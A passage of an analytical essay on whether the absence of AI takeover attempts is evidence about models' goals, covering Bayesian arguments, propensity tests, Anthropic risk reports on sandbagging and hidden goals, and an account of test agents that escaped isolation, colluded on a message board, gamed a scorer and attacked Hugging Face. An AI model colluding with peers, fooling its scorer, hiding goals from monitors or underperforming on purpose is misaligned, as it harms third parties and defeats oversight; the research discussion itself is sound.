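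Whether a model attempts a takeover depends partly on its own estimate of its chances, as in the inequality used earlier. Weakness therefore deters an ambitious model only if the model realises it is weak. A weak model that overestimated its chances would try and fail, and people would probably notice.

### The quarrel over weak models

In 2025, LessWrong readers argued over this question in the comments on an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist about how chatbots got their characters. Nostalgebraist complained that people who worry about AI never seem to care how kind Claude is now, because in their story the bad models always come later.

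One commenter answered that Claude's kindness doesn't matter much under the original theories of AI takeover. The commenter argued that the people who first worried about takeover had not predicted that a model obviously too weak to succeed would try, so a well-behaved weak model does not contradict them. The commenter offered to weaken or withdraw this claim if anyone could produce a single counterexample.

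A second commenter asked for a passage supporting the claim, since forecasters who are never specific can always find a reading that makes them right. The commenter also argued that if power is useful for almost any goal, a model with goals should try to take power whenever it believes it can. Current models constantly make mistakes, so some should overrate their chances and make a hopeless attempt. At the very least, researchers who study the insides of models should often find them considering a takeover and dropping the idea as unrealistic. The commenter saw no sign of either, and did not think the models were too stupid to come up with the idea, which presumably appears many times in their training text.

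The first commenter replied that current models pursue goals more weakly than people do and have less coherent preferences about the future. They said that at least part of the theory would be refuted if an AI clearly could take over and didn't, without its makers having done a great deal of work to prevent it. The second commenter found it suspicious that no earlier evidence could count against the theory, even though its defenders sometimes counted recent events in its favour.

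The rules of probability partly support this complaint. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model wants to take over. They expect a 1 per cent chance of seeing it make an attempt this year, and an attempt would raise their estimate to 90 per cent. A year without an attempt must then lower the estimate, but only to about 9.2 per cent. So if an attempt would be strong evidence that a model wants to take over, seeing no attempt must be some evidence that it doesn't, but that evidence can be very weak.

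A third commenter thought that language models imitate the kinds of people found in their training text. On this view, nobody expects a model playing an office worker to plan world domination, however many mistakes it makes, though one might expect it of a model playing a head of state. The second commenter agreed, and suggested that a far more capable model playing an office worker might just do office work better and faster. The reply was that office workers don't think about ruling the world because their role makes it impossible, and that one who became president of the United States would presumably think about it much more.

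The new president in this example has both real power and a new role, with daily briefings on rival countries and advisers who expect a decision. If the power matters, an office assistant that gained it would start to think about using it. If the role matters instead, the assistant would go on filing expenses, and the danger would come from someone casting a model as a ruler. A test could separate these explanations by giving a model a clerk's job and letting it come across launch codes.

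Developers have created mild versions of that case by giving coding agents wide access to company systems. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview already had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things on the company's list, such as tampering with safety research. In the worst conduct Anthropic observed, the model took reckless measures to get around an obstacle in a task. That looks more like overeagerness to finish the task than an attempt to seize power, but none of these opportunities came close to offering decisive power.

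### A million quiet occasions

Bayes' rule shows how strong the argument from mistakes is. Suppose a model either would never try to seize power or is ambitious and tries whenever it thinks its chances are good enough. It is far too weak to succeed, so any attempt would be a mistake. Let m be the chance that an ambitious model makes this mistake on a single occasion. The chance that it stays quiet on N occasions is (1 − m)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−mN). A model that would never try is certain to stay quiet. Observing N quiet occasions therefore multiplies the odds that the model is ambitious by (1 − m)ᴺ.

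Someone who starts with a 10 per cent suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9, ends up with one of these figures after a million quiet occasions:

| How often an ambitious model misjudges its chances (m) | Chance that it stays quiet a million times | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| once in 10 million occasions | 0.90 | 9.1% |
| once in a million | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| once in 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0005% |

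The second commenter was right that mistakes make the absence of takeover attempts informative, but how informative it is depends heavily on the mistake rate, m. A tenfold change in m is the difference between mild reassurance and near certainty.

People who don't know the error rate m have to consider several possible values. If an ambitious model is equally likely to have any of the three error rates, a million occasions without a takeover attempt lower the probability that the model is ambitious from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. They also nearly rule out the highest error rate, and the chance that an ambitious model has the lowest rate rises from a third to about 70 per cent. A model that is still ambitious after this evidence is therefore probably one that judges its chances well, the kind people should fear most.

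N is harder to count than it looks. Even a deluded model may see very little that looks like a chance of power in a million requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If only one conversation in a thousand offers such a chance, a million conversations contain a thousand occasions. With m at one in 100,000, there is then a 99 per cent chance that the model makes no attempt. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes in the same places, so a thousand similar conversations may provide little more evidence than one. If people notice only one attempt in ten, the chance that they notice none in a million occasions, at the same error rate, rises to 37 per cent.

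However many times a model has not attempted a takeover, further training could still give it an interest in power. The argument from mistakes therefore counts against the idea that today's model is already ambitious and waiting for an opportunity, but it counts much less against the recipe view.

### How often models misjudge their chances

The closest measurements of m come from Anthropic's tests of whether Mythos Preview can tell when covert action is likely to succeed. One test uses SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete side tasks without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told the model to be careful and attempt only the side tasks it was confident of getting away with. Under the best version of this instruction, it attempted a single task and succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. On a second set of tasks, the instruction also led it to make fewer attempts, but they succeeded less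 often than without it. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably recognise good opportunities for covert action.

A model that fails in about two out of three attempts it was supposed to be confident about seems to have a high m, which supports the second commenter. But m concerns a much larger mistake, in which the model takes a near-zero chance of success for one good enough to risk everything on. A mediocre chess player misjudges positions in every game and still doesn't expect to beat the world champion. The more a model minds failure, the fewer of its errors would lead to a takeover attempt.

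Another of Anthropic's tests suggests the opposite. The company asked models to perform a harmless action at a set low rate, as a model might if it wanted to misbehave too rarely to be caught. When the prompt gave no obvious source of randomness, every model tested stopped performing the action entirely. Mythos Preview tended to talk itself out of acting whenever its own procedure called for the action. So a model that had decided to misbehave on one occasion in 100,000 might in practice never do so, and the absence of misbehavior would partly reflect a lack of skill at acting rarely.

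Models overstep in smaller ways, and people notice. According to Anthropic's automated monitoring, Mythos Preview was dishonest about its workarounds, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. So the monitoring can detect rare events, although nobody knows how many it misses. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The incidents included coding agents that got round safeguards against deleting files, and none was catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. These counts don't give an error rate, because the search looked for posts about scheming and people mostly post what surprises them. But they do suggest that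 a model that consistently wanted power and had poor judgement would have been caught by now.

The second commenter also predicted that researchers would find models thinking about takeover and deciding against it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study models' internal computations, spent several person-weeks looking for anything of concern in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, says that this search would probably have caught harmful goals that were active in many kinds of situation, but probably not goals that were inactive in the situations studied. Anthropic also has little confidence that a model's written reasoning is complete. The absence of such thoughts is therefore evidence against constant scheming, but they would also be absent in a model that never considers power until it has some.

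### Measuring a tendency separately from a skill

Experimenters can also mistake a skill for a tendency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a model that schemes when researchers prompt it to may only have shown that it is able to scheme. A test of tendency needs tasks so easy that skill hardly affects the result.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built such tests by altering the standard model of an exam. In that model, the probability that someone answers a question correctly is

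P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts. Too much of a tendency can, so they gave each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u and multiplied two curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and the system does well if θ falls between the limits, a range they call the ideal band. Suppose a system can choose $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the 1 per cent chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, so only a system between the two extremes makes the best choice, the 50 per cent chance of $30.

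The scaling factor A and an adjustment to a make the probability of success 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at its edges, whatever the band's width. With limits of −2 and 4 and a starting value of a = 1, a system at 1 always succeeds. A system at −2 succeeds about half the time, one at −3 about 20 per cent, and one at −4 about 6 per cent. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve disappears and the model reduces to the ordinary exam model. A capability is therefore in effect a tendency that a system cannot have too much of.

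The researchers tested four traits: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion versus introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Each trait had about 250 easy three-option questions. Two options were the natural choices of systems biased in opposite directions, and a strongly biased system would have no reason to pick the third. GPT-4.1 used a written scale to mark each question's ideal band. The researchers then gave twelve models instructions that pushed them towards one end of the scale or the other, at seven strengths from −3 to +3, and also tested them with no such instruction. For each case they calculated the θ that best explained the answers.

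In most cases the measured tendency followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. Uninstructed models differed a good deal. Llama 3.2 was very risk-seeking, at −2.79, and OpenAI's o1 was somewhat introverted, at −0.94. The method also slightly improved a program's forecasts of whether a model would answer a question correctly. When the program was given the tendencies a question called for as well as the skills, its score on unfamiliar benchmarks rose by 0.019 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks like those it had been trained on, the gain was close to zero.

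*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28 traits, two of which are closely related to takeover. "Need for power" is a tendency to seek personal impact or control, and "power" as a value is a tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable. Psychologists distinguish the two in humans, but nobody has yet shown that the distinction exists in AI systems. One language model wrote the battery's 8,376 questions and another checked them. The checker recovered the intended band exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. This tests whether the questions are consistent with the written scales. The release includes no measurements of any AI system's traits.

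Using these curves to predict conduct in a takeover requires three assumptions. The first is that a model has the same value of θ in every context. The results on instructions count against this, since a system prompt can move most models up or down the scale. The measured value therefore seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a model that came to hold decisive power might be running under a very different prompt.

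Second, the curve would have to keep its shape in conditions that nobody has sampled. We can't tell where a curve turns from observations that are all alike. For o1, under the strongest instruction to be prudent about what it did not know, the fitted value was −13.68 with a margin of about 393 either way, so the answers hardly constrained it. Every observation of takeover so far is "no attempt", which fits both the ambitious system described earlier and the reluctant one.

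Third, someone would have to mark the ideal band for a situation that no system has been in. With questions about money, people can check the band by calculating which option pays best. They have no similar way to check how strong a system's need for power would have to be for it to keep control of a country.

### "Cannot" and "would not" in safety reports

Developers have to make decisions without such measurements, and their safety reports mix arguments about what a model can do with arguments about what it is inclined to do. Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 separates the two better than most. It covers sabotage inside organisations that use the model, such as corrupting safety research or planting flaws in code, which might make a later catastrophe more likely. The main concern is a model with "coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that its developers did not intend and that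 it would pursue across many situations. The report's argument rests on four claims.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Kind | What a more capable model does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce such goals | would not | Past models become a poorer guide |
| Tests and monitored use found no such goals | would not | Clean results mean less if the model can hide its goals |
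| The model could not hide such goals from the tests | could not | Fails once the model can keep a secret reliably |
| It could not carry out ambitious plans under monitoring | could not | Fails once its planning and concealment are good enough |

The first claim is that such a model is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and the third is that it is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding" them. A claim about what a model could not do, like the third, is true only up to some level of capability, so it has to be checked again for every new model. The first is about what a model would not do, and it could stay true at any level of capability, but people may lose their grounds for believing it.

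They lose those grounds because the second claim depends on the third. Clean test results are good evidence only if a model with bad goals would have failed the tests. Anthropic supports the third claim partly with the argument from mistakes, applied to hiding instead of takeover. In internal testing, Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored available tools or deleted files by accident, even in work for which Anthropic had trained it heavily. Anthropic argues that a model this careless would probably have revealed a hidden goal somewhere in a very large number of monitored interactions. When Anthropic told it to do a side task secretly while a monitor read its reasoning, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time. As models become less careless and better at keeping secrets, this support for the third claim weakens, and so does the second claim.

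By April, Anthropic had given up much of the "could not" argument. It judged that Mythos Preview "may be capable of performing all the tasks required" for the harms on its list, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. It still claimed that the model could not do these things secretly and at the first attempt. The report therefore estimates separately whether the model would attempt a harm and whether an attempt would succeed.

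Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Similarly, the expected harm from a model can rise even as its propensity to do harm falls.

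Anthropic also listed possible reasons its assessment had found no such goals. The model might have no dangerous tendencies, it might have hidden them, or it might never have met a situation that brought them out. Anthropic thought hiding unlikely because the model was poor at keeping secrets. It found the last possibility harder to exclude, and one of its own exercises shows why. Researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and Anthropic's audit did not detect this. A real chance at decisive power would be an even rarer condition, and no audit can include it.

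The "could not" claims are less certain because a model with bad goals would have a reason to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on tests of secrecy. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 at guarding a password and at taking an action at a set low rate, which surprised Anthropic. The company thought deliberate failure was unlikely, partly because the model would have had to choose a believable level of failure without showing this in its written reasoning. A version trained to comply with harmful requests did no better at secret side tasks, which makes it less likely that the model was holding back out of reluctance. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these tasks, so it may have skill that the tests did not reveal.

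The tests show what a model can't do only if it was trying, and what it wouldn't do only if it couldn't have hidden its goals. Anthropic avoids this circularity by relying on earlier models. It thinks those models were too weak to hide bad goals in wide use, so their good conduct is evidence that its training tends to produce good models, and a reason to trust a slightly more capable model trained in much the same way. The February report says that this reasoning can't show in advance that all future models will be safe, because it needs a predecessor that was similar and not much weaker. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than earlier ones, and Anthropic gave the argument less weight.

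Outside reviewers have also relied on the absence of incidents. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two versions of the February report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is the quiet-occasions argument, which is fairly strong for a model that reviewers believe is bad at hiding but will be weaker for models that hide well. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's risk report for February to July, Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

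## Can tools, scaffolding and extra computing power stand in for missing capabilities?

A developer who wants to know how next year's model will behave could try to approximate it now by giving today's model better tools, a longer memory, a thousand copies of itself and a hundred times the usual reasoning budget. With these additions, today's model might manage tasks that otherwise only its successor could do. Its weights would stay the same, so its behavior would be evidence about the present checkpoint. The approach is attractive because it avoids further training, which might change the model's goals. It works only if the additions supply the missing capabilities and the resulting behavior is still the model's own.

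### What each addition supplies

Tools provide new information and new actions, which thinking alone can't replace. *LLM Capability Limits* (Yi Liu, 2026) gives a small example that amounts to asking a system whether two coins landed on different sides while letting it see only one. The system will be right half the time however long it reasons, but it can always be right if it also sees the second coin. A new tool can also make a system worse on a fixed budget, because methods that used to work may now use more of that budget.

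**Memory** matters because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long project soon exceeds that limit. A common remedy is to have the model write a summary of its earlier work and continue from that. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) did this whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Runs could then last for tens of millions of tokens, but the model lost any detail that the summary left out.

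**Thinking time** helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so one that writes out its reasoning computes more before it answers. Researchers measure the effect with a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about three minutes when it could not write out any reasoning. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, when it worked with tools and written reasoning. The tasks were different, so the ratio means little, but much of what current agents can do evidently depends on the text they produce as they work.

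**Copies** can make separate attempts at one problem or divide a large job between them, although they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Eliciting a capability or creating one

If a new model can do something its predecessor was never seen to do, training may have made a rare behaviour common or produced one that the predecessor could not reach at all. If the behaviour was merely rare, a developer could have found it in the older model by looking harder, so it is reasonable to hope that testing the older model can preview what its successor will do.

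*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines elicitation and creation in terms of a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. Post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, elicits a capability if it only makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. Li and Liu argue that, contrary to a common assumption, training on examples can create capabilities and training on rewards can merely elicit them, because the examples may come from a stronger model and rewards may only amplify what the model already did occasionally.

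The mathematics shows how a rare behaviour can become common without anything new appearing. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and let R(y) be the reward for it. Many training methods reward good responses while penalising the model for straying from where it started. Let β be the strength of that penalty. The best the trained model can then do is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

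Training multiplies the odds of a good response against a bad one by e raised to the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the good response appears once in a hundred tries, the gap is 5 and β is 1. Since e⁵ is about 148, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 3:2, and a model that nearly always failed now succeeds 60 per cent of the time. On a benchmark, this looks like a new skill. But if the good response had a probability of one in a trillion, the same training would raise it only to about one in seven billion.

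Li and Liu propose sorting claims about training by sampling the original model many more times. If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand tries, 3,000 tries will produce it at least once with a probability of 95 per cent, provided somebody can recognise it. Li and Liu call such behaviours the tail of what the model does. They distinguish these from behaviours behind a barrier, which need a long series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling almost never produces them. Crossing the barrier takes a change in how the model produces its attempts, such as adding search software that saves promising partial work. Li and Liu report no experiments with this test.

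The test is better at showing that a behaviour was elicited than that it was created. If the behaviour appears, the original model could already produce it, but 3,000 failures are compatible with a rate of one in a million. The answer also depends on how many times the model is sampled. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited sampling almost nothing would count as created.

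People can also disagree about whether extra software brings out a capability or creates one. Li and Liu list search among the things that can extend what a model can do, while Yi Liu counts search and checking as ways of realising capabilities a system already has. They differ because Li and Liu start from the model under ordinary sampling, and Yi Liu starts from the whole deployed system. So a current checkpoint that could run a takeover only with elaborate search software has that capability on Yi Liu's account but not on Li and Liu's.

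### How much the additions have brought

Specialised scaffolding brought surprisingly little benefit in at least one careful comparison. METR (February 2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It resampled the results to see how often each product would come out ahead. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples, which is about even. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 and Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

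The comparison has limits. Both products are built for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to respond. The measurement is also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval around Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so a scaffold that improved the horizon by half might go unnoticed.

More computing power has helped a good deal in some fields and hardly at all in others. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five hard benchmarks, with budgets much larger than testers typically use. They also tried dividing the largest budget among ten separate runs, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

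| Benchmark | Budget in tokens, usual to largest | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
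| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

Larger budgets raise scores on the two software benchmarks only a little, partly because testers already give models large budgets for them. On HealthBench the models stopped improving early, and making ten attempts helped only if somebody could pick out the best one.

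A larger token budget can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon, measured as the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time, from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, the sevenfold gain (about 2.8 doublings) would equal about 13 months of progress. This is the best evidence I can find that a model with a larger budget can preview a later one, by matching the average score that a model released a year later gets on an ordinary budget.

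AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test, so an older model that matches a newer one's score by using a larger token budget is solving a different set of problems. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. A developer who gives today's model a larger budget therefore sees a preview of next year's model on today's budget, but people worried about a takeover are concerned with next year's model using all the resources it could get.

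Extra computing power sometimes cannot close the gap. The Last Ones, one of AISI's tests, simulates a 32-stage attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped making progress well before its tokens ran out, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview, released seven months later, also levelled off, but only after completing most of the stages. On the other benchmarks, newer models likewise improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more reliably. Reductions in token use were less consistent.

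These results do not establish that training created these capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five runs per task under each set of conditions, and a behaviour that appears in one run out of a hundred has only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in five. The older models could not do the harder tasks within five runs, which is what a developer needs to know before relying on a preview, but they might have succeeded occasionally with more runs.

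Previewing a takeover would also take a lot of computing power. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, or a little more slowly, and that a week's work takes billions. A year's work is about fifty times as long. If the relationship held that far, which nobody has checked, a year's work would take 15 to 50 times as many tokens as a week's.

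### Fifty tries and a checker

The strongest argument that scaffolding can replace skill comes from arithmetic. If a model gets each step of a ten-step plan right 5 per cent of the time and has one try at each, its chance of completing the plan is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the model can instead try each step up to 50 times, with a checker that always recognises a correct step, the chance that all 50 tries at a step fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 per cent. Each step then succeeds 92.3 per cent of the time, and the chance of completing the plan rises to 0.923¹⁰, or about 45 per cent.

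The model is no more skilled than before, but the checker saves each success and discards the failures, so the model doesn't have to get ten steps right in a row. On average, it needs fewer than 20 tries per step.

| Chance of success on one try | One step, with 50 tries | Ten steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.999% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 92% | 45% |
| 2% | 64% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 39% | 0.01% |

Giving a model many tries may therefore show what its successor could do. A later model that gets each step right 92 per cent of the time on its first try would complete the plan as often as the earlier model does with 50 tries per step. The table also shows a steep drop, because a model that is only slightly too weak almost never completes the plan. A tester who sees a model fail with 50 tries per step could be wrong to conclude that the plan is far beyond it, since 300 tries per step would raise the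 1 per cent model's chance of completing the plan to about 60 per cent.

The arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent, and real tries often aren't. A 5 per cent success rate may mean that the model has a 5 per cent chance at every step, or that it always succeeds at one step in twenty and never at the others, in which case extra tries don't help. If half the steps have a 10 per cent chance and the other half have none, the average is still 5 per cent, but with 50 tries a randomly chosen step succeeds only about half the time, and ten in a row succeed about once in a thousand. The results from AISI show signs that tries are not independent. On four of the five benchmarks, when McFadyen and colleagues did not tell the models whether their answers were right, at least 92 per cent of the runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, even though it had budget left.

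Even a checker that rarely accepts failed tries can sharply lower the chance of completing a plan, because most tries fail. If it wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failed tries, the chance falls from 45 per cent to 11 per cent, and if it accepts 5 per cent, to about 0.1 per cent. Consistent with this, AISI finds that extra computing power helps most with code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where an agent can run a program or test a solution, and may help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

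Some steps allow only one try. If one of the ten steps does, the chance of completing the plan drops to 2.4 per cent, and if two do, to 0.13 per cent. A model can rerun a crashed program within seconds, but an official who receives a suspicious offer may call the police, which rules out a second attempt. Staying hidden for a year is hard both to check and to repeat. Anthropic's remaining "could not" claim about Mythos Preview, that it could not do harm secretly at the first attempt, concerns steps of this kind. Scaffolding can make up for weakness at writing code long before it makes up for weakness at the steps a takeover would depend on.

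### Whose choices does the test record?

Even where keeping the best of many tries makes a model more capable, it makes it harder to tell how the model itself tends to behave. Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 2 per cent of its tries, and the shortcut always scores best on the task. Software that makes 50 tries and keeps the best will take the shortcut 64 per cent of the time, just as it would raise a 2 per cent success rate to 64 per cent. Software that throws out every harmful try will never take it. The weights are the same in both cases, so neither rate is the model's own propensity.

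A tester can record all 50 tries and report that the selected behaviour appeared in 2 per cent of them. This works for a single step but less well for a long task, because the try that the software keeps becomes part of the text that the model reads next. After ten such selections, the model is continuing a history that it would almost never have written by itself. If it then behaves ruthlessly, it may be because that history describes an agent that has already done so ten times.

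Some scaffolds use copies of the model to choose between possible actions. In Triframe, the scaffold that METR used for GPT-5, one copy suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate them, and the software carries out the highest-rated action. Although all these choices come from the same weights, a model that would rarely propose an action might still rate it highly when asked to compare it with others.

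Longer reasoning and better memory interfere less with a preview of a successor's conduct, because the model still decides what to do at each step. Unfortunately, having something outside the model select its answers can raise scores much more. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the models' scores by 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. On mathematics and the computer tasks, the difference was too small to be sure of, perhaps because models could check more of the work themselves. The preview is therefore most trustworthy in fields where the model can check its own work.

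### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 it became a practical question whether a disposition belongs to the model or to the whole assembly. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills and meant to keep each one isolated. Three researchers, two for METR and one for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the result (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They reported that about 1,200 agents had found one another on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

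Together, the agents reached milestones that, in the investigators' view, even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, although nobody had changed their weights or designed a scaffold for them. Some of that progress came from agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test in order to get information for the others. Communicating with other copies made up for a capability that each agent lacked.

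The agents' aims were fairly narrow. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the test's tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and agents given these tasks set out to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives each. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the scorer. These labels are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check them closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself supplied about 5 per cent of the attackers and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

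There is a good case for attributing the conduct to the model. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. When nearly every copy responds in the same way, the cause is probably something the copies share. One agent that knew the attack was outside its task reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That looks like a disposition to join in when the assigned task is hopeless and other agents are already breaking the rules. The disposition is in the model's weights, but testing one agent at a time would not reveal it, because the agent would have no peers to join.

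The group also had properties that no member had. One agent judged the others' actions malicious and stayed out, and the attack continued without it. Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did, and although a handful considered alerting people, none tried. But even a much better model could have produced a group with some attackers. If each of 533 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of joining, the chance of at least one joining would have been 99.5 per cent. One attacker is much less dangerous than 500, unless it can persuade others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

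*Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) describes a swarm whose members could "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". The agents' motives support only part of this claim. Agents did widen their aims from their own tasks to those of the group, and a few gave up their own prospects for the group, but nearly all of them were still after information about how the test was scored. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded whether they would have done something much worse in other circumstances and how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher did mention that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

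About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The incident is therefore direct evidence about that prototype in a group, weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, and weaker still about whatever OpenAI trains next. None of the agents came near decisive power, and none seems to have been looking for it. The incident is relevant to the takeover claim because a group of existing models gained abilities that its makers had not given it, then did things that they had not predicted from the individual models.

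### Margins for later enhancements

Developers can't test a model with every tool and scaffold that someone will invent after its release, but they can leave a safety margin by setting the threshold for tighter precautions below the capability level they consider dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends such margins because dangerous capabilities may arise unexpectedly. It also points out that better scaffolding can make existing precautions inadequate even when the model hasn't changed.

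The measurements above suggest roughly how large a margin would need to be. Suppose a developer thinks that a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take people 40 hours. If a larger budget could multiply its time horizon by seven, as in AISI's cybersecurity tests, the developer should act when its ordinary tests show a horizon of a little under six hours. If the true horizon might also be four times the estimate, as at the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.5, the developer would have to act at about an hour and a half. Using both allowances is probably too cautious for most fields, since extra tokens gained almost nothing on HealthBench. A single margin for all risks will be too wide for some and too narrow for others. The margin also shrinks over time, because tokens get cheaper and more people can afford the large budget.

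Published policies are mostly vaguer than this. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Outsiders need to know that level of risk to judge whether a margin is wide enough. Plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developer were among the weakest parts, and most of them described research still to be done.

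METR has tried to build a margin into its judgements. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), its evaluation of GPT-5 assessed the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from that model "or near-future models". It concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous through automated AI research or through models copying themselves beyond human control. When OpenAI later produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and judged that the earlier conclusion still held. One reason it gave was that OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or affordances. The agents on the message board, however, acquired a new affordance in the middle of a test without OpenAI intending it.

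## Does a model that believes it has power behave like one that has it?

Better tools and bigger budgets change what a present model can do. A tester can instead change only what the model believes it can do. In the inequality used earlier, p is the system's own estimate of its chance of success, so a system that is wrongly certain of winning makes the same choice as one that is rightly certain. Undercover police rely on the same fact about people. When a dealer sells to a plain-clothes officer he takes for a customer, the sale shows that he is willing to sell drugs.

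### Four cases of belief and power

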